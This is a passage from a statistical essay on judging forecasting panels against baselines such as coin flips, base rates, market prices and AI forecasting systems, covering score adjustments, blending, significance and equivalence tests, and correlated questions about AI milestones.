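Here aᵢ measures how badly the forecaster does in general and bⱼ measures how hard the question is. Suppose the superforecasters score 0.12 on old questions and a new AI system scores 0.17 on new ones. An older model scores 0.15 on the old questions and 0.20 on the new ones. The superforecasters and the new system each beat the older model by 0.03, so their adjusted scores are equal.

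The calculation assumes that the older model was equally good both times. If its knowledge had gone out of date, the new questions would look harder than they were and the new system would get too much credit. Dominus explains that ForecastBench reduces this risk by excluding models from the difficulty estimates more than a year after their training data ends. But the chain of comparisons can still be long. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the superforecasters and GPT-4.5, the best model in their October 2025 comparison, had no questions in common.

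The other half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The main leaderboard measures the difficulty of each of these questions by the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. On the 57 of these questions that have resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.017. Subtracting the market's error assumes that each question is as hard for everyone else as it is for the market. Dominus finds that when the market's error rises by one unit, the average forecaster's rises by only about two thirds of a unit, so the adjustment favors anyone who happens to get harder questions. The distortion is negligible for the questions the superforecasters got.

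The adjustment is still a large improvement on raw scores. In the organisers' simulations, which Dominus reports, the adjusted ranking correlated at 0.91 with the forecasters' true ranking, against 0.64 for the raw Brier score. But the published numbers can't be compared across dates, because the leaderboard adds the average difficulty of all resolved market questions back to each adjusted score before converting it to a scale of 0 to 100. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026 because the pool of questions had become harder, though they had made no new forecasts.

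### Losing to a baseline and still improving it

A skill score can't show whether a panel adds information to the baseline, and neither can subtracting the market's score from everyone's score on each question. *Beyond Brier* points out that if all forecasters answer the same questions, this subtraction changes their scores but not their ranking.

Fair and Shiller's regression tests for added information directly. For yes/no questions, an analyst can use the logistic version,

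log-odds of the event = α + β × log-odds of the panel's forecast + γ × log-odds of the baseline's forecast,

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If β is zero, the panel adds nothing. Twenty outcomes aren't enough to estimate three coefficients well, so it is often simpler to mix the two forecasts and score the mixture. Let w be the panel's weight and D the average squared gap between the panel's forecast and the baseline's. Then

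blend's Brier score = w × panel's score + (1 − w) × baseline's score − w(1 − w) × D.

Giving the panel some weight therefore improves on the baseline whenever the panel's score is worse than the baseline's by less than D. A panel with a poor score can still be useful if it disagrees with the baseline often enough and is sometimes right when it does.

In the following invented example, a trend baseline and a panel forecast twenty milestones, of which 14 arrive on time.

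| Number of milestones | Trend baseline | Panel | Arrived on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 90% | 90% | 8 |
| 4 | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| 4 | 30% | 90% | 2 |
| 4 | 30% | 30% | 1 |

The panel's Brier score of 0.202 is much worse than the baseline's 0.142, giving it a skill of −0.42. But a simple average of the two forecasts beats both, at 0.136, and putting 30% of the weight on the panel improves the score to 0.130. The panel helps because it separates milestones that the trend baseline treats as equally likely. All eight milestones that both rated at 90% arrived, but only three of the four that the panel doubted did.

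The evaluator should choose the weight before the questions resolve. If they pick the best weight afterwards, even a panel that guesses at random will usually seem to deserve some weight, positive or negative. With so few questions, a single outcome can also change the best weight substantially. If one fewer of the four milestones that only the panel favored had been reached, the best weight on the panel would have been about 8%.

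Cassi, an AI forecasting company, informally blends its system's forecasts with market prices on ForecastBench. When a forecast differs substantially from the market price, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports that this step improved the system's Brier score by nearly 0.01. The price evidently contained information that the system had missed. To find out whether the system also adds information to the price, one would have to test whether mixing its forecast into the price improves on the price alone.

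### Metaculus's record on AI questions

A 2023 dispute over Metaculus's forecasts about AI depended on the choice of questions and baselines. Vasco Grilo's *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* examined the Community Prediction, a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. The Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 on questions in the site's "artificial intelligence" category. Grilo called this close to random, because answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

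Metaculus replied that this category contained only some of its AI questions. On all 64 of its resolved yes/no questions about AI, the Community Prediction scored 0.207, a skill of 0.17 against the coin flip. On 88 questions about quantities, its continuous ranked probability score was 0.096, against 0.172 for an even spread over the allowed range. That skill of 0.44 is much higher, but it depends on how wide the question writers made the ranges.

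Metaculus also argued that nobody could call a score of 0.207 near chance without evidence that the crowd was miscalibrated. It ran a simulation in which each question resolved yes with the probability the crowd had given, and the crowd still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. This argument fails because someone who always answers 50% can also be calibrated.

A better argument for Metaculus's conclusion is that ignorant forecasters who give forecasts other than 50% score worse than 0.25 on average. Someone who chooses at random between 30% and 70%, for example, scores 0.29 on average. A crowd that gave forecasts other than 50% on 64 questions and still scored 0.207 probably knew something about them.

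Grilo's later analysis, from April 2023, provides a fairer baseline. The table gives Brier scores averaged over the time each question was open, with the number of questions in brackets. The Metaculus Prediction is an algorithm that weights users by past performance. The base rate for each question uses only questions that had resolved before it was published.

| Questions | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction | Earlier base rate |
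|---|---|---|---|
| "Artificial intelligence" category | 0.234 (46) | 0.175 (46) | 0.271 (35) |
| All AI categories | 0.210 (64) | 0.160 (64) | 0.248 (56) |
| All subjects | 0.127 (1,735) | 0.122 (1,735) | 0.247 (1,372) |

The question sets differ slightly between columns, so small gaps mean little, but the crowd beat the earlier base rate in every row. In the narrow category, it lost only to a base rate calculated in hindsight. About 36.5% of those questions resolved yes, and always answering 36.5% would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the crowd's original 0.237.

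The Metaculus crowd therefore beat chance on AI questions, as Metaculus said, but not by much, as Grilo said. The averages also include forecasts made shortly before the answers were known. When a tenth of each question's lifetime had passed, the Community Prediction scored 0.226 on the 64 AI questions, a skill of 0.10. The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.182 at the same stage. Weighting the same users by their records could therefore have given readers considerably more early information about AI.

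A somewhat later record is similarly mixed. Open Philanthropy (2023) examined forecasts of quantities from a Metaculus tournament on AI progress. About 70% of the final forecasts did better than spreading probability evenly over the question's range. Their average log score was 0.70, on a scale where an even spread scores zero and higher is better. The average for all of Metaculus's resolved questions about quantities was 2.17. The tournament's score may be lower because AI is hard to forecast, or because the tournament's questions had narrower ranges. These figures describe how a crowd performed up to mid-2023, when a reader's alternatives to the crowd's forecasts were much weaker than they are now.

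### AI systems as the new baseline

When Karger and colleagues first ran ForecastBench in 2024, the best AI models did about as well as the median forecast from a survey of people with little or no forecasting experience, and significantly worse than superforecasters. The survey median ranked second on the leaderboard then, but by October 2025 it had fallen to 22nd, behind multiple AI models.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that several AI systems were "statistically indistinguishable from superforecaster-level accuracy". One-sided tests of the null hypothesis that a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median. The institute considers this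 important because many of these questions concern novel, one-off events.

A high p-value shows only that the test didn't find a difference, and this test could easily have missed one. The superforecasters' market score is based on 57 questions. Dominus calculates a 95% range of 0.002 to 0.035 for their advantage over the market price and 0.006 to 0.040 for that of Cassi's system, so either could be clearly better than the other. The institute says that the results fit parity better than AI superiority, and that its extrapolation from the 2024 human forecasts becomes less reliable with time. It plans a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

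Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally discuss questions in teams and revise often. The objection is reasonable, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services. An expert panel that deliberates might do better than the human baseline on ForecastBench. Good Judgment also notes that Metaculus's professional forecasters have led the bots in every quarterly contest on the site. But *Telling the Future* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup that summer, while cautioning that such results are more like exhibition matches than strict tests.

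It is also unclear how much of the AI systems' success on market questions comes from their own forecasting rather than from the market prices they see. ForecastBench shows participants a recent market price, and the superforecasters saw one too. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus compared ForecastBench's own simple runs of AI models with and without the price. On the leaderboard's scale, where always answering 50% scores 50, the typical run scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The leading systems have search tools and are surely better than these simple runs, but an AI system that performs well with a market price may be a much weaker baseline on an AI milestone that no market covers.

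Even with these doubts, beating 50%, a base rate or the public median no longer shows that a reader should pay for a panel, because several AI systems can beat the public median too. It still shows that the panel knows something. A panel that loses to such a system may still be worth consulting if its members know things that are not online. Testing whether a blend of the two forecasts beats the system's forecast alone would reveal this.

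Most existing panels can't be compared fairly with an AI system on questions they have already answered. Their members made those forecasts before good AI systems existed, and a current model may have learned the outcomes in training. A fair comparison requires new questions that the panel and the AI system answer on the same day.

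## How much a few resolved questions can show

A panel can beat a fair baseline by luck, and over twenty questions the effect of luck is often as large as the difference a reader hopes to measure. The reader can use the formula for the Brier score to work out the size of this effect, and therefore how many questions are needed. These calculations usually assume that the questions are independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is when questions share a cause.

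### The luck in a lead

Let q be the panel's forecast for a question, r the baseline's forecast, and x the outcome, 1 or 0. The panel's lead on that question is the baseline's Brier score minus the panel's:

(x − r)² − (x − q)² = (q − r)(2x − q − r).

A forecast of 70% leads a forecast of 50% by 0.16 if the event happens and trails it by 0.24 if it doesn't.

Only x is random here, and the formula multiplies it by 2(q − r). If the event's true probability is p, then x has a variance (the square of its standard deviation) of p(1 − p), so the lead has a variance of 4p(1 − p)(q − r)². The variances of independent questions add up, so the average lead over N questions has a variance of

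(1/N²) Σ 4pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)(qⱼ − rⱼ)².

The true probabilities are unknown, but 4p(1 − p) can't exceed 1, so MacKay can derive a limit that depends only on the forecasts. If δ is the root-mean-square gap between the two sets of forecasts (the square root of the average squared gap), then the standard deviation of the average lead is at most δ/√N.

The specialists' 70% and the coin flip's 50% differ by 0.2 on every question, so the standard deviation of the specialists' average lead over twenty questions is at most 0.045. If 70% is the true probability, the standard deviation is 0.041 and the expected lead is 0.04, so luck typically changes the result by about as much as the expected lead. The specialists then have an 11% chance of trailing the coin flip after twenty questions and another 11% chance of tying it exactly.

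MacKay derives a rule of thumb from the same limit. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 10 points, then after 100 questions a score difference of more than 0.02, which is two standard deviations, makes it hard to believe that they are equally good. Even if one forecaster knows the true probabilities and the other is off by 10 points, the expected lead is 0.01, so the better forecaster would pass MacKay's threshold only about 16% of the time. MacKay won his department's first World Cup contest by 0.002 over 64 matches and concludes that he probably got lucky.

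### Two null hypotheses

Asking whether the panel "beats the baseline" could mean testing either of two null hypotheses, and rejecting one takes about four times as many questions as rejecting the other.

The null hypothesis tested so far is that the baseline is exactly right. A broader null hypothesis is that the panel's expected score is no better than the baseline's. If the panel forecasts 70% and the baseline is 50%, the panel has the better expected score only if the true probability is closer to 70%, so the broader hypothesis includes every true probability up to 60%.

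Suppose the true probability is 55%. The baseline is then off by 5 points and the panel by 15. With enough questions, a test will show that the baseline is wrong, but the panel will still have the worse score.

The number of questions needed depends on the null hypothesis's probability p₀ and the true probability p₁. A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects p₀ if the share of events that happen is more than 1.645 standard errors above it, because a normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by that much 5% of the time. For the test to have 80% power, p₁ must lie another 0.842 standard errors above this threshold:

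p₁ − 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁)/N) = p₀ + 1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)/N).

Solving for N gives

N = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

If the panel's true rate is 70% and the null hypothesis is 50%, the numerator is 0.822 + 0.386 = 1.208. Dividing by 0.2 and squaring gives 36.5, so 37 questions are needed. If the null hypothesis is instead that the panel scores no better than 60% (p₀ = 60%), the numerator is almost the same, at 1.192, but the denominator is only 0.1, so 142 questions are needed.

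| True probability and panel's forecast | To reject "50% is exactly right" | To reject "the panel scores no better than 50%" |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 36.5 | 142 |
| 90% | 7.2 | 25.3 |

Testing a correct forecast of 90% takes far fewer questions. The normal approximation is rough for so few questions, but an exact calculation confirms that eight are enough to reject the 50% baseline with 81% power.

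Twenty questions are therefore too few to test a panel that says 70%, under either null hypothesis. The chance of rejecting the 50% baseline is 42%, and the chance of showing that the panel scores better than that baseline is only 11%, because at least 17 of the 20 milestones would have to be met on time. If 14 are met on time, the p-value is 0.058 for the first null hypothesis and 0.25 for the second.

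Which null hypothesis matters depends on how the reader will use the panel. A reader who must choose between the two forecasts needs to know which scores better. Someone who already has the baseline and can blend the panel's forecast with it needs to know only whether the panel should get any weight, and the first null hypothesis is closer to the right test of that. If the true probability is 55%, the best blend puts 25% of the weight on the panel and 75% on the baseline. The panel has a better expected score than the baseline exactly when its best weight is more than half, which is why the second null hypothesis is much harder to reject.

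MacKay's limit also gives a quick estimate of how many questions are needed when a panel's forecasts vary from question to question. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities has an expected average lead of δ² over a rival whose forecasts differ from them by δ. Over N questions, the standard deviation of that average lead is at most δ/√N, so about 6.2/δ² questions are enough for 80% power to detect it. That is about 155 questions for a typical gap of 20 percentage points, 620 for 10 points and 2,500 for 5 points.

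### Tests for a short record

The p-values of 0.058 and 0.25 come from the *exact binomial test*, which adds up the probabilities of every count at least as high as the observed one. It needs no normal approximation, but it applies directly only when all the forecasts are the same. When they vary, an analyst can simulate the null hypothesis that the baseline is right by drawing an outcome for each question using the baseline's probability, scoring the panel and the baseline, and repeating this many thousands of times. The p-value is the share of simulations in which the panel's lead is at least as large as the one observed.

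A *permutation test* instead checks whether a panel can tell likely events from unlikely ones by reassigning its forecasts to the questions at random and counting how often the shuffled forecasts score as well as the real ones. In the calibration example, the answer was yes for nine of the ten questions the forecasters rated more likely and for five of the other ten. A random split of the twenty questions into two groups of ten would do at least that well 7% of the time. The test is useless for specialists who say 70% every time, because shuffling identical forecasts changes nothing.

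The *paired t-test*, the most common choice, divides the average lead by a standard error estimated from how much the lead varies between questions. It suits long records and moderate forecasts but can fail badly on rare events. Suppose a panel gives each of twenty unlikely events a 2% chance, the baseline gives each 10%, and none of them happens. The panel leads by 0.0096 on every question. Since the lead never varies, the estimated standard error is zero and the panel looks certain to be better. But the panel's expected score is no better than the baseline's if the true probability is 6% or more, and at 6% there is a 29% chance that none of the events happens.

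The *bootstrap* has the same weakness. It draws twenty questions at random from the original twenty, allowing repeats, and calculates the average lead. It does this thousands of times to see how much the average varies. If the panel had the same lead on every question, every draw would give the same average.

The table applies these methods to the specialists' record of 14 milestones out of 20. Its permutation test is a different version that randomly switches the two forecasters' scores on each question.

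| Method | What it tests or estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 50% is exactly right | p = 0.058 |
| Exact binomial | the panel scores no better | p = 0.25 |
| Permutation, switching scores | leads of either sign are equally likely | p = 0.20 |
| Paired t-test | the average lead is zero | p = 0.18 |
| Bootstrap | the average lead | 95% range of −0.04 to 0.12 |
| Likelihood ratio | 70% against 50% | 5.2 |

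The permutation and t-test results are lower than the exact 0.25 partly because both tests rely on assumptions that don't quite hold here. For example, the permutation test assumes that a lead of 0.16 is as likely as a deficit of 0.16, but the specialists always either lead by 0.16 or trail by 0.24.

The 14 successes are only 5.2 times as probable under the specialists' forecast as under the coin flip. No other constant forecast, even one chosen with hindsight, would have produced a higher likelihood ratio, because 70% is exactly the share of milestones that arrived. Reading the p-value of 0.058 as odds of about 16 to 1 against the coin flip would therefore overstate the evidence.

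For a short record, the exact or simulated test is the safest of these, reported with the likelihood ratio. An interval for the lead is also worth reporting because it shows how large an advantage or disadvantage is still plausible. The specialists' interval runs from somewhat worse than a coin flip to three times their expected advantage.

### Checking the results as they arrive

Questions rarely resolve all at once, and a reader will want to check the panel's record after each one, but ordinary p-values are valid for only one check. A reader who applies the exact binomial test after every question from the fifth to the twentieth has about a 10% chance of rejecting a correct 50% baseline at some point. The chance is 2% for a reader who tests only once, after the twentieth question.

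The likelihood ratio can solve this problem. The reader starts with a product of 1 and, after each question, multiplies it by the probability the panel gave to the outcome divided by the probability the baseline gave it. For the specialists, the multiplier is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 if the milestone arrives on time and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 if it doesn't. If the baseline is right, these two multipliers are equally likely and average 1, so the product's expected value stays at 1. A theorem by Jean Ville shows that the product then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however many questions are added. The reader can therefore check after every question and reject the baseline once the product reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting it wrongly.

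If the specialists' 70% is right, the product takes an average of 36 to 41 questions to reach 20, about the same as the 37 needed for a test with a fixed number of questions. After 14 successes in 20 questions, the product is only 5.2, so the reader would have to wait for more questions to resolve.

A similar method tests whether the panel scores better. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, multiply together terms of the form

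1 + λ × (the panel's lead on the question),

where the analyst must choose λ before the question resolves and keep it small enough that the term can't become negative. If the panel has no expected lead, each term averages 1 or less, so a product of 20 is again strong evidence. For the specialists, the best choice of λ is about 1.04, which gives a multiplier of 1.17 for a success and 0.75 for a failure. After 14 successes in 20, the product is just 1.5. If 70% is right, it takes roughly 140 questions to reach 20.

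Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, instead ask whether the panel has been better on average so far, even if it was worse on some questions. They also construct intervals for the average lead that remain valid at every check. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones, so with few questions they will often include both a large lead and a large deficit. For a panel whose questions resolve over several years, the extra width seems reasonable because it lets evaluators check the results at any time.

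### Contests between imaginary forecasters

In a simulated contest, the experimenter knows the true probabilities and can see how often the better forecaster wins. Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* compares a perfect forecaster, who always states the true probability, with several noisy ones. In each of 1,000 runs, the computer drew 1,000 true probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated an outcome for each. It then added random noise to the log-odds of the noisy forecasters' predictions. The same amount of log-odds noise moves a 50% forecast by more percentage points than a 95% forecast.

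A forecaster with a noise level of 0.5 was off by an average of 6.5 percentage points but still beat the perfect forecaster in about 24% of contests with 50 questions. A forecaster with twice as much noise won about 8%. The perfect forecaster needed far fewer questions to win than to demonstrate that it was better. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a paired t-test found a significant difference less than half the time.

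One reader of the Metaculus analysis asked whether it matters which of two forecasters is better if 100 questions aren't enough to tell. The analyst replied that being consistently off by about 10 percentage points does matter, and that standard tests have trouble detecting even an error that large. This seems right for anyone who acts on a probability threshold, such as the couple planning a wedding. They might choose a different venue if the chance of rain were 45% rather than 35%, although that difference barely changes a Brier score.

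### Choosing a winner afterwards

The risk of being misled by luck grows with the number of forecasters. In Aldous's simulated tournament, 300 contestants answered 100 questions with true probabilities ranging from 5% to 95%. Each contestant missed the true probability by the same amount on every question, randomly too high or too low. That amount ranged evenly from 0 for the best contestant to 30 percentage points for the worst.

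The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate ones never won. Between any two contestants, however, the more accurate one was more likely to win. A contestant whose forecasts were off by 5 points beat one whose forecasts were off by 15 about 92% of the time.

This happened because the best contestants gave almost identical forecasts and so had almost identical scores. The weaker ones scored worse on average, but their scores also varied more, and there were many of them. Suppose all 100 events have a 50% chance. A perfect forecaster always has a total Brier score of exactly 25. Someone who says 30% or 70% at random averages 29, with a standard deviation of 2. The luckiest of a few hundred such people will probably score around 23, almost three standard deviations better than average.

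In Aldous's model, the paradox is strongest when the best contestants are nearly perfect. When he made everyone less accurate, with errors ranging from 15 to 45 points, the better contestants again became more likely to win, though by less than one might expect. He acknowledges that it is unrealistic to assume that contestants don't lean consistently towards high or low forecasts and that their errors are independent. Real forecasters read the same evidence and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so they would produce fewer lucky combinations of errors than his contestants do. Aldous also quotes research that counts against dismissing tournament winners altogether. Superforecasters, whom organisers chose for their high scores in one year, remained unusually accurate in later years. If their first scores had been mostly luck, their later scores should have fallen back towards the average.

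A panel of eight is much smaller than Aldous's tournament, but choosing its best member after twenty questions is still risky. Suppose every milestone has a 50% chance and each specialist says 40% or 60% at random. Each specialist has a 25% chance of scoring better than someone who correctly says 50% every time, and there is a 90% chance that at least one of the eight will do so. There is a 15% chance that at least one will lean the right way on 15 or more questions, and 15 would give a p-value of 0.021 for a specialist tested alone. A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of specialists. The best specialist would then have to lean the right way on at least 16 questions to meet the stricter threshold of 0.6%.

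The same problem arises when an evaluator chooses the aggregation method or the scoring rule after seeing the results. Two aggregates (the mean and the median), two scoring rules and four baselines give 16 ways to compare a panel with a baseline, and the most favorable is likely to overstate the panel's skill. Dividing the threshold by 16 would be too strict, because the 16 results are closely related. An evaluator does better to name one comparison in advance and treat the others as exploratory. With plenty of questions, an evaluator can choose the best expert or aggregate on one set and test the choice on another, but splitting twenty questions in half would leave only ten for the test.

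### Metaculus's professionals against its bots

Since 2024, Metaculus has run contests between a small panel of people and a team of AI systems. It chose the panel's ten members, whom it calls Pro Forecasters, for their records on its platform and for explaining their reasoning clearly. In the Spring 2026 contest, they had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The AI systems forecast during the last hour and a half of those three days, without seeing the panel's forecasts. For yes/no questions, each side's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

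Metaculus avoided choosing a winning team in hindsight by ranking the bots on questions the professionals didn't answer, then entering the ten best as a team on the questions both sides answered. When it tried other team sizes afterwards, a team of four bots did best, but Metaculus warns that the differences between teams of up to ten were too noisy to support any particular size.

For a yes/no question, the head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. Negative scores favor the professionals. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, for example 41% when the professionals gave 50%.

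| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

About a hundred questions were enough to reveal a large gap between the professionals and the bots, but not to show whether it was changing from one season to the next. Metaculus reported a one-sided p-value of 0.00001 for the professionals' lead on 93 questions in the second quarter of 2025. The bots' scores seemed to get worse between late 2024 and mid-2025, but all four intervals include −15, so their true standing may not have changed. The jump between mid-2025 and Spring 2026, however, is much too large to be luck.

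In Spring 2026, the professionals led by 1.25 points over 99 questions, with a one-sided p-value of 0.247. On the 63 yes/no questions, they led by 2.51 points. Since the scores are logarithms, the yes/no results add up to a likelihood ratio of about 4.9 in the professionals' favor, nearly as strong as the specialists' 5.2.

The professionals also had the better score on 64% of all the questions. A test that only counts wins would give this a one-sided p-value below 0.01, but the professionals did not win convincingly, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Counting wins can reward a bad forecaster. Someone who says 1% for events that have a 5% chance will be closer to the outcome on 95% of the questions than someone who correctly says 5%, but will have a worse expected score under any proper scoring rule that distinguishes the two forecasts. An evaluator who saw the data before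 choosing whether to count wins or compare margins could support either conclusion.

In Summer 2026, the professionals' lead shrank to 0.26 points, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. Wilson concludes only that the sample doesn't provide enough evidence to confirm the professionals were ahead.

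### What it would take to show equality

A gap of 0.26 points with a p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives the table's approximate interval for Summer 2026. Either the professionals or the bots could be ahead by 6 points. The p-value is not the probability that the two groups are equally good, and many other possibilities fit the data almost as well.

The spring contest had a much lower two-sided p-value, 0.49, but its narrower interval excludes a professional lead of 6 points, which the summer result doesn't. A high p-value can come from two forecasters being equally good or from a noisy comparison. In the running example, if specialists correctly give each milestone a 70% chance of arriving on time, exactly 12 of 20 will do so in 11% of cases. The specialists' average lead over the coin flip is then zero, and a two-sided t-test gives a p-value of 1.

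To support a claim of equality, an analyst needs an *equivalence test*. The analyst first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least that large in either direction, and the analyst must reject both possibilities. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

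For the summer contest, the 90% interval runs from about −5.6 to 5.0, so the result would establish equivalence only for a margin above 5.6 points. The spring interval runs from about −4.3 to 1.8 and would establish equivalence for a margin of 5 points. On this scale, 5 points is the difference between giving an outcome 50% and giving it about 52.5%, which many readers would consider negligible. But the margin has to be chosen before the results are known, because otherwise an analyst could pick one just wide enough to contain the interval.

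Narrower margins require many more questions. If scores vary between questions as much as they did in the spring, and the teams really are equal, a test with a 5-point margin needs about 113 questions for 80% power, and one with a 2-point margin needs about 700. The Forecasting Research Institute's claim that AI models have probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench also needs a margin, to specify how large a difference would still count as parity.

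## When the questions share a cause

AI milestones are rarely independent, although the calculations so far treated the specialists' twenty milestones as twenty separate pieces of evidence. A new training method or a surge in spending can make many milestones arrive early in the same year, and a slow year can delay many of them together. A panel that expected fast progress will then look right or wrong about nearly all of them at once. The four AI benchmarks that surprised forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest, may likewise be closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

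### The effective number of questions

Suppose that the panel's lead over the baseline has the same variance σ² on each of n questions, and that the leads on any two questions have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the total lead is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. The average lead therefore has a variance of

(1/n²)[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = (σ²/n)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With m independent questions, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the *effective number of questions*, the number of independent questions that would provide as much evidence:

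effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0.3, the specialists' twenty questions count as about 3 independent questions (20/6.7). Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.3 here.

Even a small correlation matters when there are many questions. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give the same factor, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, for groups of related observations, and warn that ignoring it can cause large errors in big groups even if the correlations are very small. When the questions were independent, 37 were enough to test a correct 70% forecast against a coin flip with 80% power. It takes about 140 questions to get the same evidence if ρ is 0.02, and no number is enough if ρ is above 0.027.

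The table shows what this does to the specialists' record of 14 milestones out of 20. The p-values test the 50% baseline, but they allow each year to have its own success rate, which varies around 50% by enough to produce the stated correlation. (The rate follows a beta distribution, a standard choice for an uncertain probability.)

| ρ | 20 questions count as | 100 questions count as | p-value for 14 out of 20 |
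|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 0.058 |
| 0.05 | 10.3 | 16.8 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 0.32 |

With ρ at 0.3, all twenty milestones would have to arrive on time for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

### Forecasts in both directions

The ρ in the formula is the correlation between leads, not between outcomes, and the two can have opposite signs. The formula for the panel's Brier lead multiplies the outcome by 2(q − r), where q is the panel's forecast and r is the baseline's. When the panel is above the baseline on two questions, its leads have the same correlation as the outcomes. When it is above the baseline on one and below it on the other, the correlation changes sign but not size, because a fast year raises the panel's lead on one question and lowers it on the other. The same is true of the log score.

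Suppose that every pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.3 and the baseline is 50%. A panel that says 70% twenty times has an effective number of 3. If it says 70% on fifteen questions and 30% on five, the number is about 9. If it says 70% on ten and 30% on ten, the number is about 29, which is more than the number of questions, since whatever a fast year adds to half of the scores it takes away from the other half. (When pairs differ, the formula uses their average correlation.)

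A panel that is more optimistic than the baseline on every question is mostly making one prediction, about the overall pace of progress. If it is above the baseline on some questions and below it on others, it is predicting which milestones will come first, and twenty questions can test that much better. Changing the baseline can also change ρ, because forecasts that are all above 50% may fall on both sides of a baseline that assumes the trend continues.

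Forecasters can also improve their chance of ranking first by gambling on the shared cause. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system forecasting 2025 political and economic events in September 2024. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election, so a system that assumes one winner has a better chance of topping the rankings than one that averages over both possibilities.

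They illustrate this with a hidden coin toss that decides whether a series of later tosses will each have a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. One forecaster always says 2/3, another always says 1/3, and a calibrated one always says 1/2. If the hidden coin favors heads, their expected log scores per toss are −0.64, −0.87 and −0.69. If it favors tails, the first two scores swap. The calibrated forecaster has the second-best expected score either way, and over twenty tosses it comes first only about 18% of the time, even though the correlation between tosses is just 0.11. After a single year of fast progress, the most optimistic of several panels may similarly score best without having known anything the others didn't.

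### Where the dependence comes from

*Several thresholds on one benchmark* are the most obvious source of correlation between questions. A system that scores 90% has also passed 80%. If there is a 70% chance of reaching the lower threshold and a 50% chance of reaching the higher one, the two outcomes have a correlation of 0.65. Thresholds that are far apart are less of a problem, since chances of 90% and 10% give a correlation of only 0.11.

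Suppose five of the specialists' twenty questions are about whether the best score on one test will reach 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% by December 31. The best score today is 45%, and everyone expects one laboratory's next model to pass all five thresholds and no other model to pass any. The specialists give the model a 70% chance of coming out in time, so they forecast 70% on each of the five questions. It comes out in mid-December, and all five questions resolve yes the same afternoon.

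If those five are among the 14 successes, a three-week delay would have left only nine and changed the specialists' average lead over the coin flip from 0.04 to −0.06. Counting the release as one event leaves ten successes out of 16. The p-value then rises from 0.058 to 0.23, and the likelihood ratio in the specialists' favor falls from 5.2 to 1.35.

The effective number of questions also depends on how the evaluator averages the scores. Averaging all twenty gives the release five times the weight of any other event, so the effective number is only 10, assuming the other fifteen questions are independent. Averaging the five related scores first and counting the result as one question raises it to 16, so dropping duplicate questions can make a test more precise.

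*Several benchmarks passed by one model* create the same dependence, but it is harder to see because the questions look separate. A single strong model may settle questions about a coding test, a mathematics test and a science exam.

Questions with *overlapping time windows* both depend on what happens during the overlap. Suppose one question is about growth in AI revenue from January to June and another is about growth from April to September. If the monthly changes are independent and equally variable, the two totals have a correlation of 0.5 because they share half their months. For yes/no questions about whether each total will exceed its median, the correlation is about 0.33.

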